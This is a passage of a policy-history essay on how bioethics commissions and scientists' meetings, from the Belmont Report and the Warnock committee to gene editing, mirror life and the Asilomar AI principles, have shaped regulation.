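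The wording of the 1981 rules is strong evidence that the commission changed policy. It made less difference than its reputation suggests, though, because the department had already issued basic rules in May 1974 and required review boards for the research it funded before Congress passed the Act. The commission mainly improved an existing system and gave reasons for it. It is also hard to say how much the rules protected people. The Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, wrote in *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1995) that gross abuses seemed to have become less common after the reports, but left open whether the reports were the cause.

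The rules spread to other parts of the government a decade later. In June 1991 a group of federal departments and agencies adopted a single policy, usually called the Common Rule. The FDA's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991) reproduces it. The President's Commission, which succeeded the National Commission, had recommended uniform rules. HHS's overview, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects ('Common Rule')*, still describes the American system as heavily influenced by the Belmont Report.

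### The definition of death

Congress asked the President's Commission to study the definition of death, among other topics. For centuries doctors had declared people dead when their heartbeat and breathing stopped. By the 1960s a ventilator could keep a patient's heart beating after the whole brain had permanently stopped working, so doctors needed to know whether they could turn off the machine or remove organs for transplant. Kansas passed a law recognising death by brain criteria in 1970. Other states followed with different wording, so the same patient could in principle be legally dead in one state and alive in another.

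The legal definition of death is a matter for the states, so the commission could not set it by federal rule. It worked with the American Medical Association, the American Bar Association and a national body that drafts model laws for the states, and they agreed on a short text, the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the act, a person is dead if either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. *Defining Death* (1981), the commission's first report, recommended the act to every state. Legislators who agreed could introduce the text as a bill.

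Most states adopted the commission's definition of death or something close to it. Gray writes that a majority revised their definition as the commission had recommended, while *What's the Use* (Brian and Cook-Deegan, 2017) credits the report with influencing the law in every state. The lower estimate is safer, because some states had acted earlier and others wrote their own version. New Jersey later made an exception, on the advice of its own bioethics commission, for people whose religion rejects the brain criteria.

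The commission probably did not change the direction of the law, since states had spent a decade moving towards accepting brain death. Its former members and staff credited it with making the laws uniform sooner. But some of the staff told Gray that the executive director, Alexander Capron, had played down real philosophical problems in the definition to protect an emerging consensus, and philosophers have since published similar criticisms. A report that examined these problems more closely might have been philosophically stronger, but it would have given the fifty state legislatures more to argue about.

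### The Warnock committee and the 14-day limit

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. Doctors who used the technique often had embryos left over, and scientists wanted to study them, but no British law dealt with embryos outside the body. In July 1982 the government appointed a 16-member committee, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend policies. It included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and the developmental biologist Anne McLaren. The government had no legal duty to respond to the committee's report.

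The committee reported in July 1984. It proposed that Parliament allow research on human embryos only under licence from a new statutory authority, and make it a crime to keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Three members opposed all research on embryos. Another four accepted research on leftover embryos but opposed creating embryos for research, so the committee divided nine to seven on whether to allow their creation.

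The 14-day limit had a basis in biology. About 15 days after fertilisation, a groove called the primitive streak appears in the embryo, marking where the body will form. Until about then, an embryo can still split into identical twins, so some people argue that it is not yet a single individual. It also has no nervous system at that stage and cannot feel pain. Among the witnesses, the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists preferred a limit of 17 days, when the nervous system starts to develop, while the British Medical Association favoured 14. An American advisory board had also proposed 14 days in 1979.

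Warnock did not think biology alone could determine when embryo research should stop. The committee acknowledged that development is continuous and that no stage is more important than the others, but it wanted a precise limit to reassure the public that research would not go further and further. If the law had banned research once an embryo could feel pain or became a person, laboratories and courts would have had to argue about when that happened. An inspector can check a limit set in days by comparing two dates in a laboratory's records. Scientists also benefited because they knew in advance what was legal. However, this argument supports having a fixed limit without justifying the particular one chosen, and scientists have since pressed for a longer period.

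Parliament was hostile at first. Most of the speakers in a Commons debate in November 1984 opposed embryo research. In February 1985 the House voted by 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister, that would have allowed people to create or keep an embryo outside the body only to help a particular woman have a child. The bill had enough support to pass, but its opponents used parliamentary procedure to delay it until it ran out of time.

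Supporters of research spent the next five years building their case. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body that applied the 14-day limit, which showed that laboratories could work under it. Scientists and patients formed a campaign group called Progress and told members of Parliament how research might prevent miscarriages and inherited diseases. The government stayed neutral, offering a bill with two alternative clauses, one banning research and one allowing it under licence, and letting its members vote as they wished. In April 1990, days before the vote in the Commons, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid passing on a genetic disease. The House voted 364 to 193 to allow research.

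Few opponents seem to have changed their minds between the two votes. The number of members voting against research fell by only 45, from 238 to 193, while the number voting for it rose by 298. Less than half of the House had voted on Powell's bill in 1985, and a general election was held before the second vote, so most of the change came from members who had not voted in 1985 or had not yet been elected. The campaign and the prospect of preventing disease probably did more than the committee's reasoning to bring them to vote.

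The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 nevertheless followed the committee's plan closely. It prohibits anyone from keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days. Breaking the rule is punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses and inspects clinics and research projects. To keep the regulator independent of the people it regulated, Parliament barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing it and limited them to fewer than half of the other seats.

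The Warnock committee's main contribution was to publish a complete and workable alternative to a ban on embryo research before Parliament came close to passing one. Without that alternative, members who disliked both unrestricted research and Powell's bill would have had nothing definite to support. Britain would probably have regulated IVF without the committee, and others had thought of the 14-day limit first.

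### Commissions that left few laws

President Clinton created the National Bioethics Advisory Commission by executive order in 1995. James Childress, one of its members, recalled in *Reflections on the National Bioethics Advisory Commission and Models of Public Bioethics* (2017) that its first priority was protecting research subjects. But in February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and Clinton gave the commission 90 days to report on cloning people.

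The commission reported on time and concluded that trying to create a child by cloning would be unethical for the time being, because the technique was too dangerous for the child. It recommended that Congress ban such attempts for three to five years and then reconsider. Clinton agreed and sent Congress a bill along these lines, but Congress did not enact a ban. Hardly anyone in Congress wanted cloned babies, but members disagreed about whether to ban the cloning of embryos for research as well. The commission had largely avoided that question because it would have reopened the dispute over the moral status of the embryo.

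In the order creating the President's Council on Bioethics, President George W. Bush told its members to explain competing moral positions rather than concentrate on finding consensus. In July 2002 the Council, led by the physician and philosopher Leon Kass, unanimously opposed cloning to produce children but split ten to seven on cloning embryos for research. The majority wanted a four-year moratorium, and the minority wanted to let the research proceed under regulation. Congress enacted neither proposal, and both sides there could quote distinguished Council members who agreed with them.

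The number of laws it produced may be the wrong measure of Kass's Council, since it was not trying to produce many. Gilbert Meilaender, a member, wrote in *On Bioethics in Public*, published in The New Atlantis, that the Council aimed to help the public and its representatives think about what biotechnology means for human life. The Council also could not have shaped Bush's policy on human embryonic stem cells, because he announced it in August 2001, five months before the Council first met.

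In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium that ran on a genome its researchers had assembled from laboratory-made DNA. President Obama asked his bioethics commission, led by the political scientist Amy Gutmann, for advice on synthetic biology within six months, and it reported that December. The commission recommended "prudent vigilance", with better coordination between agencies and regular reviews of the risks, but no new laws at that stage. It rejected both a moratorium and a hands-off approach. Dozens of environmental and other groups protested that the recommendations were too weak. We can infer little about the commission's influence from the lack of a law afterwards, because the government would have left the statutes alone whether it followed the commission's main advice or ignored the report.

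### What the evaluations measured

Gray's study for the Institute of Medicine is the most systematic comparison of individual reports. He counted citations and asked former members and staff of the two early commissions to rate each report. The table gives some of their ratings, and Gray's account suggests who would have had to act on each report.

| Report | Very successful | Partly successful | Largely or wholly unsuccessful | Who could act on it |
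|---|---|---|---|---|
| **National Commission** | | | | |
| Belmont Report | 10 | 1 | 0 | Review boards and the health department |
| Research on the fetus | 7 | 5 | 0 | The health department, which had to wait for it |
| Research on people in mental institutions | 2 | 6 | 3 | The health department, under little outside pressure |
| Special study of new technologies | 1 | 3 | 5 | Nobody in particular |
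| **President's Commission** | | | | |
| Forgoing life-sustaining treatment | 12 | 1 | 0 | Courts, hospitals and legislatures |
| Defining death | 9 | 2 | 0 | State legislatures |
| Informed consent in medicine | 4 | 7 | 2 | Individual doctors |
| Compensation for research injuries | 1 | 4 | 7 | The health department, under little outside pressure |

These are insiders' opinions, and Gray admits his methods were unlikely to bring out the most critical views. But the low ratings are more convincing than the high ones, because insiders had an interest in remembering their work as important and little reason to invent failures.

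The Institute of Medicine committee that commissioned Gray's paper used broader criteria, including the quality of a body's reasoning, and found that it could not apply them as a simple checklist. It suggested that the National Commission's success might have been impossible without the duty to respond. The National Academies report also describes several failures, including a congressional bioethics body that had "crashed on the shoals of abortion politics". In 1988 an expert panel approved research on transplanting tissue from aborted fetuses, with safeguards, but two presidents kept a funding ban in place until 1993. Some critics thought the panel would have been more persuasive if it had developed a general argument rather than answering a list of ten questions, but that seems optimistic given how firmly both administrations opposed abortion.

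In 2003 Elisa Eiseman of the research organisation RAND published a study of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission. She traced how the president, Congress, federal agencies and others had responded to the commission's reports, and credited the commission with contributing to policy even where Congress had not legislated. A working group at the National Academies later cited her study among its evidence that commissions had influenced policies, public debate, and state and federal law. Tracing responses is a good way to find adoption that a search of statutes would miss, but it does not by itself show whether the government would have acted anyway.

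The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, published a special report in 2017, when the closing of Obama's commission was about to leave the United States without a national bioethics commission. According to the report's introduction, *Public Practices and Personal Perspectives*, the topic and the authors came from the commission's last two public meetings. The essays are therefore reflections by people close to such bodies and don't measure their effects in a uniform way.

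Brian and Cook-Deegan argue that a commission can be useful without changing a law. It can educate the public, give politicians time to think while tempers cool, or even help a president by giving him something to reject. In 1994 an NIH panel recommended allowing scientists to create embryos for research under certain conditions. Clinton rejected the idea within hours, which made him look moderate, and then adopted many of the panel's other proposals. These uses are real, but so varied that almost any commission could claim one. The claim that a commission improved public understanding needs its own evidence, such as a change in what people know or how they argue.

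### Why mandate, timing and topic seem to matter more than eminence

Gray's ratings let us compare reports while holding the members' reputations nearly constant. The same eleven people were responsible for the Belmont Report and for the special study of new technologies, which Brian and Cook-Deegan call barely coherent. Their eminence cannot explain why the Belmont Report became a standard reference and the special study was forgotten. The members cared about research ethics, knew the subject and had a department waiting for their answer, but they had little interest in the special study and left most of it to a contractor.

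Gray found the staff of the President's Commission better qualified than its members, and eight of the eleven members lost their seats in 1982 after a change of president. The commission's report on forgoing life-sustaining treatment still succeeded. Judges and hospitals were facing cases they did not know how to decide, and they wanted guidance. The report on compensating injured research subjects was also careful work, but few people were asking for it and the research establishment opposed it.

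All these commissions had at least some respected members, so this comparison cannot show how an unknown group with an ideal mandate would fare. A commission may need some standing to be heard, even if more standing adds little.

A duty to respond helps, but officials can meet it without changing anything. The department answered the National Commission's report on people in mental institutions by proposing rules in November 1978, but never made them final. By then the commission was finishing its work and could not press for more. Gray found that both commissions' early reports had the best chance of adoption, partly because the members and staff were still there to follow them up.

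The consequences of government inaction also matter. In the United States, the Ethics Advisory Board, which proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, had to review any IVF research before the health department could fund it. The department never acted on the board's main report and disbanded the board in 1980. With no board to approve projects, federally funded IVF research practically stopped, so opponents of embryo research could block federal funding by leaving the board's seats empty. In Britain, embryo research was legal unless Parliament banned it, so opponents needed a new law, and ministers who wanted to settle the matter had to put it to a vote.

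It is hard to judge a commission by how often legislators adopt its advice, because a commission can raise that rate by choosing topics on which it is hardly needed. Legislators readily adopt advice on questions where agreement is already close, as it was on brain death, but they might soon have reached the same policy without it. Advice on cloning embryos or on fetal tissue could have made a greater difference because there was less agreement, but this also made the advice much more likely to fail.

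## Biologists' meetings since 2015 on gene editing and mirror life

National bioethics commissions advise governments that can act on their recommendations. In 2015 biologists returned to the older method of calling a meeting themselves, this time about changing the genes of human embryos. In 2024 another group warned against creating mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Both groups had Asilomar in mind. But in 1976 NIH could bind most American molecular biologists by changing the terms of its grants, whereas no single funder or government had similar power over either of the new fields.

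### The gene editing statement of 2015

In 2012 scientists showed that they could use CRISPR-Cas9, part of a system that protects bacteria from viruses, to cut DNA almost anywhere they chose. The method was cheap and easy to learn. If someone uses it on an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, the change can reach every cell of the resulting child and pass to the child's descendants. Biologists call this germline editing.

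Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, brought a small group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists to Napa, California, in January 2015. Berg and Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference, took part. *Trust in Science* points out that the group called Asilomar the "original discussions" of these issues, and that Asilomar's reputation as a success made it a powerful precedent.

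The group published its conclusions in *Science* that April. Hurlbut (2015), in *Limits of Responsibility*, describes them as a call for a worldwide moratorium, but the group used milder wording, saying it would "strongly discourage" attempts to produce edited babies while the discussion went on. Nobody had appointed the members, who called themselves "interested stakeholders". In October, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which had an official mandate, went further. It called for a halt to germline editing and warned that such editing could lead to eugenics (Genetic Literacy Project, *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing*, 2015).

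In December the US National Academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held an international summit in Washington. Its twelve organisers, chaired by Baltimore, wrote the closing statement, and the participants did not vote on it. The organisers supported laboratory research on edited embryos as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy. They thought it would be irresponsible to go further until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Any use would also need regulatory oversight.

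Scientists can at least partly test whether editing is safe, but nobody had a way to test for the consensus, because the organisers did not say whose society they meant, how broad the agreement had to be or who would announce it. Officials therefore could not check whether this condition had been met, as they could with Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research.

The condition became less clear in February 2017, when a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials of germline editing might be acceptable for serious inherited diseases, under strict criteria. The committee wanted the public to take part in continuing reviews but did not require prior consensus.

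### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already prevent transmission by washing sperm, so the editing met no medical need. Neither girl had the natural mutation known to protect people from HIV, and one still seemed to have a working copy of the gene.

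Three days after the news broke, He Jiankui defended the experiment at the second international summit, in Hong Kong. Baltimore told the audience there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". In their closing statement, the organisers called the work irresponsible, citing its weak medical justification, poor design, ethical failings and secrecy. They asked for an independent investigation but not a moratorium, and wrote that it was time to define a path towards responsible clinical trials.

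Some of their colleagues disagreed. In a March 2019 article in *Nature*, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, asked governments for a moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country would decide for itself.

He Jiankui knew the scientific debate over gene editing when he carried out his project. He had attended meetings on the ethics of gene editing, cited the National Academies' 2017 report in support of his project and published his own ethical principles, which the journal later retracted. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some urged him to stop. None made the plans public, and the summits had created no office to which they could report him.

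### Whether the statement or national law restrained anyone

Chinese law had not stopped He Jiankui either. Health ministry rules from 2003 barred clinics from altering the genes of human embryos for reproduction, but they had no criminal penalty of their own, so in December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the three defendants had forged ethics documents and confirmed that a third edited child had been born.

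China's legislature then made it a crime, from March 2021, to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in serious cases. Offenders face up to three years in prison, or up to seven if the case is especially serious. The timing suggests that the scandal led to the new offence, since five years had passed after the summit statement without one.

Elsewhere, much of the law predated the summits. A 1997 Council of Europe convention prohibits changes to the genes that people pass on, and Britain's embryo law already barred clinics from implanting edited embryos. In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it.

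The scientists' influence on American policy is harder to judge. Since December 2015, the month of the first summit, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial of germline editing. But a House committee had drafted the ban that summer, so the summit cannot have caused it. The Napa article might have contributed, as might an April 2015 paper in which Chinese scientists reported the first edits to human embryos in a laboratory.

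A Russian case suggests that regulators can help prevent the birth of gene-edited babies. In 2019 the Moscow biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to produce such babies, first to prevent HIV infection and later to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he did not go ahead. But Rebrikov had said he would seek official approval, so his case shows little about how regulators would affect someone prepared to act in secret.

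Nobody has confirmed another birth of an edited child since those in China. Legal bans, He Jiankui's imprisonment and laboratory evidence that editing can damage an embryo's chromosomes all discouraged imitators, so it is hard to credit this to the 2015 statement. The statement probably had a smaller effect by giving scientists and ministries an agreed standard, which helps explain why they condemned the experiment within days.

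At the third summit, in London in March 2023, the organisers again found heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". In May 2025 three organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. By November the American start-up Preventive had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent disease. A privately funded company does not need a research agency's money, so a rule like NIH's would not cover some of the people most likely to try heritable editing.

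The Stanford lawyer Hank Greely, who attended the Napa meeting, thought it impossible to draw conclusions about how well the Asilomar method worked from only a couple of examples, as he wrote in *On Asilomars*. Mirror life has since provided another example, in which the scientists began much earlier.

### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. The two forms have the same parts but, like left and right gloves, do not fit the same things. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. In principle it would work normally, because its parts would still fit one another.

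A mirror bacterium would be dangerous because its molecules would fit poorly with those of other life. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and most antibiotics work by attaching to a target of the right handedness. The viruses and single-celled predators that limit natural bacteria might not be able to attack a mirror one. It could not digest many natural nutrients, but *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) explains that some nutrients have no handedness, and that without predators a mirror population might grow on those alone. Such an organism could only come from a laboratory, because evolution could not reverse all the molecules at once.

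Scientists raised the danger of mirror cells in *Science* in 1992, but research funders later treated building them as an attractive challenge. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that wanted "to design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Chinese and European agencies paid for related work.

In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), together with a long technical report. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) quotes their main recommendation, that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with engineered safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead. The condition is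 easier to apply than the one for gene editing because it depends only on evidence, but the scientists did not name anyone to judge that evidence.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American policy institute, several of the leading scientists who now oppose mirror bacteria had previously tried to make them. They were arguing against their own projects, so their warning is more credible than one from rivals or outsiders.

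The evidence for the danger is still mostly theoretical. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. It is less certain that immune systems would miss them. The immune system uses some sugars that differ in chirality across species to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, so it may be better prepared than the warning implies. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the centre, told Ireland that laboratories could test this without bringing mirror life any closer.

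Others worry that restrictions would hinder useful chemistry. Mirror versions of single proteins break down slowly in the body and may make good drugs. Titus argues in *Mirror Life* that banning research outright would confuse a speculative future with what scientists can do now, and prefers safeguards that change with the science. The 2024 paper did not call for a ban that broad. Most people in the debate accept mirror molecules but not mirror organisms, and they disagree about the steps in between.

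### What funders and governments have done about mirror life

The main responses up to the summer of 2026 appear in Ireland's article and in documents from WHO, the British government, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General. Another response, a joint American and Chinese statement, appears in GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter for biosecurity groups.

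| Date | Body | Response | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | UKRI, Britain's main public research funder | Listed mirror biology in its guidance on research with potential for misuse | People and organisations it funds, who must follow the guidance |
| By February 2026 | Several American funders | Said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, or that the work they fund should not enable it | Their own grantees |
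| By February 2026 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | Nobody |
| February 2026 | WHO | Explained the risks and referred states to its existing guidance | Nobody |
| March 2026 | UN Scientific Advisory Board | Called for international guardrails well before mirror life is possible | Nobody |
| By July 2026 | Nuclear Threat Initiative and China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | Agreed that nobody should ever create such organisms | Nobody |
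| July 2026 | British government | Promised to work with experts on understanding and reducing the risks | Its own departments |

The funders' refusals are the most substantial result. In 2019 public agencies on three continents were paying for work towards mirror cells or their main components. After the warning, the scientists who wrote it did not believe that anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria. The scientists who gave up the work probably caused much of this change. But nobody could have finished a mirror bacterium by 2026. The usual estimate is that it would take another 10 to 30 years, so funders have not yet had to refuse anyone who was close to succeeding.

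Fewer institutions reached the same view independently than the number of reports and meetings suggests. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the warning, asked the National Academies for a workshop and provides the secretariat for an international policy group under the Carnegie Endowment. *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists the group's four co-chairs, who serve as individuals and include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. If the co-chairs become convinced of the danger, they will have more influence over grants than most of the people who wrote the warning.

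No government has yet had to decide which mirror-life research to ban. Fady wants scientists to start with a rule against research that leads directly to mirror life, and was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted even that. The mirror ribosome is a harder case. Ribosomes make proteins in cells, and a mirror version would let companies produce mirror drugs much more easily, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to making a mirror cell. Some scientists would ban it, while Fady could accept it if nobody ever put one into a living or synthetic cell. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that at a panel in Geneva that year, the science adviser Gérard Escher preferred a few narrow red lines to a sweeping global framework.

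A narrow rule is easier to agree on, but someone may still break it. A response in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology) argues that any system of rules must expect violations, and that other defences can limit the harm from most dangerous technologies. There may be no such defence against a mirror bacterium once it has escaped. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life, which would help inspectors but would not cure an infection.

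Mirror life is nevertheless easier to restrain than germline editing. No patients are waiting for it, and the WHO expects chemists to be able to make enough mirror molecules for medicine without mirror bacteria. For now, the work also needs large investments, so a few funders can block most of it. But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the UN board's warning that further progress could cut the cost and allow a wider range of people to try it.

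### The 2025 Asilomar meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Participants included social scientists, artists and Indigenous organisations as well as biologists, officials and companies. Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute organised the meeting. Kong (2025), in *On Trust*, recalls that participants hoped to contribute as much to the next fifty years of biotechnology as the 1975 meeting had to the previous fifty.

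They worked on five themes:

- pathogen research and biological weapons
- artificial intelligence and biotechnology
- synthetic cells and mirror life
- engineered organisms outside the laboratory
- how to frame the future of biotechnology

The first and fourth of these show how much the subject had changed. In 1975 the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and NIH later prohibited the release of engineered organisms. By 2025 farmers were using engineered bacteria on millions of acres of American land.

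The meeting produced no closing statement. Over the next three months, groups of participants drafted short documents they called entreaties, and others decided whether to endorse them. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, each needed support from at least 10% of attendees, and 27 passed.

With 300 participants, 10% is 30 people, so an entreaty could pass even if 270 others had declined to sign it. All 27 could have passed with

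27 × 30 = 810

endorsements, fewer than three from each participant. The threshold shows that a proposal had some support, but not that most of the meeting agreed with it.

### Promises and requests

*Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Making Science Public, compares the two meetings using a distinction from the philosophy of language between promises, which commit the speaker to act, and requests, which are attempts to get someone else to act. On this account, the biologists of 1975 promised not to proceed without containment, and NIH could ratify their promise by turning it into official rules. The signatories of an entreaty in 2025 committed themselves to nothing, so a regulator has nothing to ratify. The essay concludes that the 2025 signatories put off responsibility where their predecessors had accepted it.

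The contrast is useful, but the history of recombinant DNA only partly supports it. The clearest evidence of influence there is the 1974 letter, a request whose wording NIH copied. NIH took the containment scale from the 1975 statement, and it applied its 1976 guidelines to thousands of researchers who had never been at Asilomar and had promised nothing. The Warnock committee's report was also a set of requests, most of which Parliament enacted.

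A regulator needs a specific proposal and the power to impose it, whether or not the people who wrote it have agreed to follow it themselves. The entreaties vary widely in how specific they are. The signatories of the one on mirror life ask that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. A funder could make that a grant condition now, and some funders have adopted similar policies, though the 2024 warning is a more likely cause than the entreaty. The entreaty on releasing organisms lists characteristics for judging hazards, but an agency would still have to decide how much of each is too much.

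The entreaty on artificial intelligence proposes stricter access to riskier AI models, based on the biosafety levels of the 1970s, but says this would not be enough by itself. In one example from the meeting, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Within a month of its publication, a user had added such data and posted the new version online, which no research agency could have prevented by withholding a grant.

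Promises also matter because scientists who give up their own work show that they believe what they say and achieve part of what they are asking for. The biologists who observed the 1974 moratorium did this, as did the scientists who abandoned work on mirror cells. But such promises bind only the people who make them, and He Jiankui had not made one.

There is a good case for publishing disagreement anyway. The 1975 organisers spoke for the whole meeting despite the votes against their draft, and a narrow agenda helped them reach an agreement. A single statement from 300 people from such different professions and legal systems would probably have been vague or hidden how divided they were. Separate documents let a minority record a precise idea, and let officials find proposals that a committee would have cut to get everyone to sign. Making Science Public accepts that many voices may be more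 honest than a claimed consensus, but objects that nobody can hold them to account.

Officials still need help using the 27 entreaties, which do not always agree. In August 2026 the biotechnologists Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis in *Trends in Biotechnology* that sorted them into six groups: regulation, governance, release, data, research and community. According to Making Science Public, the two worked hard to reconcile positions that do not obviously fit together. Their analysis makes the collection easier to use, but they cannot commit the other participants to anything. Officials would learn more about the views of the participants as a whole from a count of how many endorsed and opposed each entreaty.

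Even a full count would include only those who attended. GMWatch, a group critical of genetic engineering, publicised a statement by civil society organisations that rejected self-regulation by scientists, and reported that at least one applicant was not admitted. It also published an account by an invited participant, who thought that the scientists worried about "bad actors" elsewhere but hardly about their own work, except for mirror life. The participant described a proposed set of safety levels for releasing engineered organisms. By the last day, some participants wanted to remove the word "safety" from the name of the proposal so that the name would also reflect the benefits.

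## AI scientists' principles, dialogues and assessment panels

In January 2017, eight years before the biologists' anniversary meeting, AI researchers borrowed the Asilomar method by meeting at the same conference centre and agreeing on a set of principles. Since then, they and their allies have published open letters, held talks between Chinese and Western scientists, and summarised the evidence for governments. They have had no partner like NIH. Private companies build the most capable AI systems with their own money, so the scientists can succeed only if companies or governments choose to act.

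### The Asilomar AI Principles

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held the 2017 meeting by invitation. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 155 attendees by name. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, put the number at over 1,000, but they may have confused attendees with the thousands who later signed the principles. Attendees included Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI. These four now each run a leading AI company.

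The organisers condensed a long list of views from earlier reports and asked the attendees for changes before they arrived. Small groups then rewrote the principles at the meeting, sometimes producing several versions of one. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains that a final survey measured support for every version, and that the organisers kept 23 principles that at least 90% of participants, or about 140 people, supported. An entreaty at the biologists' meeting in 2025 needed the support of only about 30 people.

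A 90% threshold favours statements that hardly anyone could reject, such as "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Even then, people supported the same words for different reasons. One principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy took it as a reason to prepare for the most capable systems imaginable. Dan Weld, another computer scientist who signed, agreed with the wording but was bothered by what he saw as a hint that superhuman AI was coming very soon.

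None of the AI principles is as definite as the biologists' containment rules of 1975. One is that designers should make sure highly autonomous systems act in line with human values, but in 2017 nobody knew how to test for that, and the principle included no guidance for companies in the meantime. The signatories also did not agree to postpone any of their own projects.

California's legislature endorsed the principles by name in a 2018 resolution, so there is no doubt where the idea came from. But the resolution only expressed the legislature's opinion and required no action. Blue and Hogan credit the principles with helping to set the agenda for later statements of AI ethics, and also argue that the principles helped industry keep control of AI governance.

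### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's most capable model and had been released about a week earlier. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

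The biologists' letter of July 1974 was the obvious precedent, but its signatories were postponing their own work, while most of the signatories in 2023 were not training systems like GPT-4. Musk, who signed the 2023 letter, had set up a new AI company that same month and might soon have had such a system. The 2023 letter's limit was also harder to apply than a list of experiments, because there was no agreed way to measure how powerful a system would be before it was trained.

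No leading company announced a pause. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter, so his company was probably following its own schedule. No government imposed a moratorium either. The clearest official response came from twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act. They agreed with the letter's core message, though not its more alarmist statements, and called for an international summit on AI.

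On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no commitments from the signatories and no policy for governments to adopt.

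The statement still reached senior politicians. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address that September and proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. Britain announced the first AI safety summit eight days after the statement came out. But the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had discussed the most serious risks with the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, so the statement may have strengthened an interest he already had. It probably made it more respectable for politicians to talk about extinction, but it is much harder to link to any particular rule.

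### Appeals in 2025 and 2026

The major appeals of 2025 were more specific. That September, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced a "Global Call for AI Red Lines" at the United Nations. Its more than 200 prominent signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should never be allowed, and to enforce the agreement. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026.

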